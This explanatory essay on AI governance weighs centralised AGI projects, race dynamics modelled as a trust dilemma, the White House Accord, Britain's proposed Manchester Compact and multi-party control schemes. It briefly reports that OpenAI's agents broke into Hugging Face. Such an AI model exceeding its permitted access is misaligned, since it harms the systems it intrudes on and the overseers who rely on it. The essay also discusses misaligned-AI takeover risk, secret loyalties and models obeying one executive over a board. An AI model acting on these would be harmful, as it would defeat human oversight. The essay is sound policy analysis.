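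A centralised project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

Overall, they think nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

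This verdict depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, at below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, the merger removes two points of risk and adds five. If it is 50%, the merger removes ten points and adds five, so it is worthwhile. People who agree about how power corrupts can therefore still disagree about centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce the takeover risk much.

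### Is one project inevitable anyway?

Some people favour a single project because they think one will emerge anyway, so it is better to design it early. Hadshar and Davidson respond in an appendix to three arguments that one will emerge.

Training costs may become too high for several developers to bear. Hadshar and Davidson answer that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. This is a little too optimistic, because competition also lowers prices. Suppose a monopolist would earn $30 billion and training costs each project $10 billion. Two projects that split the same revenue would earn $15 billion each. But if their competition halved total revenue, they would earn only $7.5 billion each, and at least one would have to leave the market. Differences between their products would make a price war less likely, and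 antitrust law would also hinder a monopoly.

The leader might also gain a decisive strategic advantage by automating its research. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk very seriously but think several measures could make it very small. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Effective computation counts better methods as extra chips.

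The rule on selling weights would limit the gap in capability rather than the time lag, so the leader would have to keep selling stronger models as its own improved, however fast research became. To enforce the rule, as with other kinds of compulsory diffusion, officials would need to know about the leader's best unreleased model.

Finally, the government may want control for national security reasons. It can get much of that control through contracts and partnerships, as it does when it buys aircraft and missiles from several companies.

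Most of these measures require a government to act before the leader can resist it. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the leader would still be hugely powerful.

### How belief in a race can start one

In 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons not to run one. They accept for the sake of argument that the first superintelligence would defeat every other military, and ask what else would follow.

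If the assumption is true, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. An AI able to defeat every army would also be exceptionally dangerous if its developers lost control of it. A lead that large would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to make the AI safe.

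Even if the United States overcame both dangers and beat China in order to protect democracy, it could lose its own democracy as a result. A weapon that could defeat every foreign army could also be used against its owner's courts, legislature and police. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. They add that a race would force the country to develop the AI quickly and in secret, without giving the public a say.

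They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists these last two payoffs the other way round, but their explanation works only in this order.) If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

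10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which means whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would do better to race whatever the other did.

Whether a country should hold back depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If it is worth more than 10, the country should always race, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its democracy.

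That is reasonable for a country as a whole, but the people who decide may see it differently. A president or project director who expects to command the superintelligence may not count weaker checks on their own power as a loss. Citizens could then be in a trust dilemma while their leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma. How accountable leaders are at home therefore affects whether countries can cooperate.

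Beliefs can also push countries into a race that both would rather avoid. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. If inspections convinced it that the Chinese risk was only 5%, it would hold back, even though its own technology was no safer.

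Anyone who argues that a race must end with one winner should consider that this prediction could encourage racing. Supporters of the concentration argument use it to call for coordination, but Aschenbrenner uses almost the same prediction to call for an American victory. A government that accepts the prediction but doubts that coordination will work has a strong reason to race harder. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

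Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends on inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI, two conditions under which inspection has worked in the past. That expectation looks doubtful in late 2026. The companies nearest to automated research also sell AI to the public, and many of their models need less computing power than outsiders had assumed. Inspectors might have to look inside ordinary commercial data centres, which governments and companies would be much more reluctant to allow.

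### The White House Accord

The United States already has a form of coordination among its leading developers. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Under the accord, each company should have strong internal controls, a team to manage them, an external auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the results (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Several of these practices were in place before the accord.

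Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed that each will form its safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

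The accord partly passes the test of known rules, because outsiders can read its general commitments. It also passes only part of the test of inspection, because the companies hire the inspectors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to audit controls that the same firm had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but history supports the objection. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a regulator for auditors and banned them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

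The accord fails the other two tests. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". If a board committee ignores an auditor's warning, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to act. A company can also abandon its commitments without anyone's permission.

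Audits could still help, because they create a record outside management's control. Duball also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outside auditor might have been harder to ignore. But the commitments are mainly about whether AI behaves safely, and an auditor could approve an obedient model that let one executive bypass the board. Audits would also have to cover secret loyalties and who may give orders to the most capable models to protect against a takeover.

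The June order on voluntary reviews before release gives officials another chance to inspect models. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* explains that they would look for cybersecurity threats. But a developer that never released its best research model would not trigger a review of it.

The industry may also create a stronger body. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine and expel American stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency. An AI version with the same powers would pass far more of the tests than the accord does. Without government supervision,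 its members could use it to keep out new competitors.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement between governments. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
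- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact would do well on inspection, especially if governments rather than developers chose the experts. It is too early to judge the rules because Britain's AI Security Institute hasn't published the standards it wants countries to discuss. The four guardrails don't include a way to stop a government or company that breaks them. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so countries would need a treaty or their own laws to enforce the compact. Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

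Human control is also different from accountability. A dictator whose AI soldiers obeyed every order would satisfy the demand that AI does what "we" want, if "we" meant the dictator. Burnham says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which is closer to accountability. But the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so it could hardly make free elections a condition of joining the compact.

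Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Without them, the compact would cover hardly any frontier developers. Inspectors also can't certify control that nobody knows how to achieve, although they could still stop a developer from going ahead without it. The AI Security Institute told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

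### Setting terms before anyone has won

The best argument for coordination is that the parties can still bargain as long as nobody has won. The winner of a race may choose to be generous, but the losers can't force it to be.

Suppose three powers are equally likely to win everything, and each values a guaranteed third of the gains 60% as much as all of them. Racing is worth 33% to each power and an equal split is worth 60%, so all three should want the deal. If one becomes 70% likely to win, it will refuse an equal split, but it might still accept half the gains if it valued that at 75%. Once it is 95% likely to win, the others have almost nothing to offer except their ability to cause trouble. Uncertainty about the winner therefore makes a fair agreement easier, and that uncertainty may not last.

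An early agreement also has to hold after the project succeeds, and it is more likely to if it divides physical control as well as votes. Five members could, for example, spread a project's chips across their territories and design the system so that any major action needed approval from three of them. If each government had an independent 10% chance of turning bad, the chance that at least three did would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a project under one government. The 0.9% figure would be higher if the same crisis or political movement affected several members. The safeguard would also fail if the AI had a secret loyalty, or if one member kept enough chips outside the project to continue alone.

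Shared control slows decisions, which could be dangerous in an emergency. The members could let any one of them pause the system but require three to agree before expanding its powers. A single government could then block useful work for selfish reasons, so a pause might end after 30 days unless two others agreed to extend it. Members would have to negotiate these rules while each still had something the others needed. China would therefore have to negotiate before the American lead grows much beyond its present four to six months.
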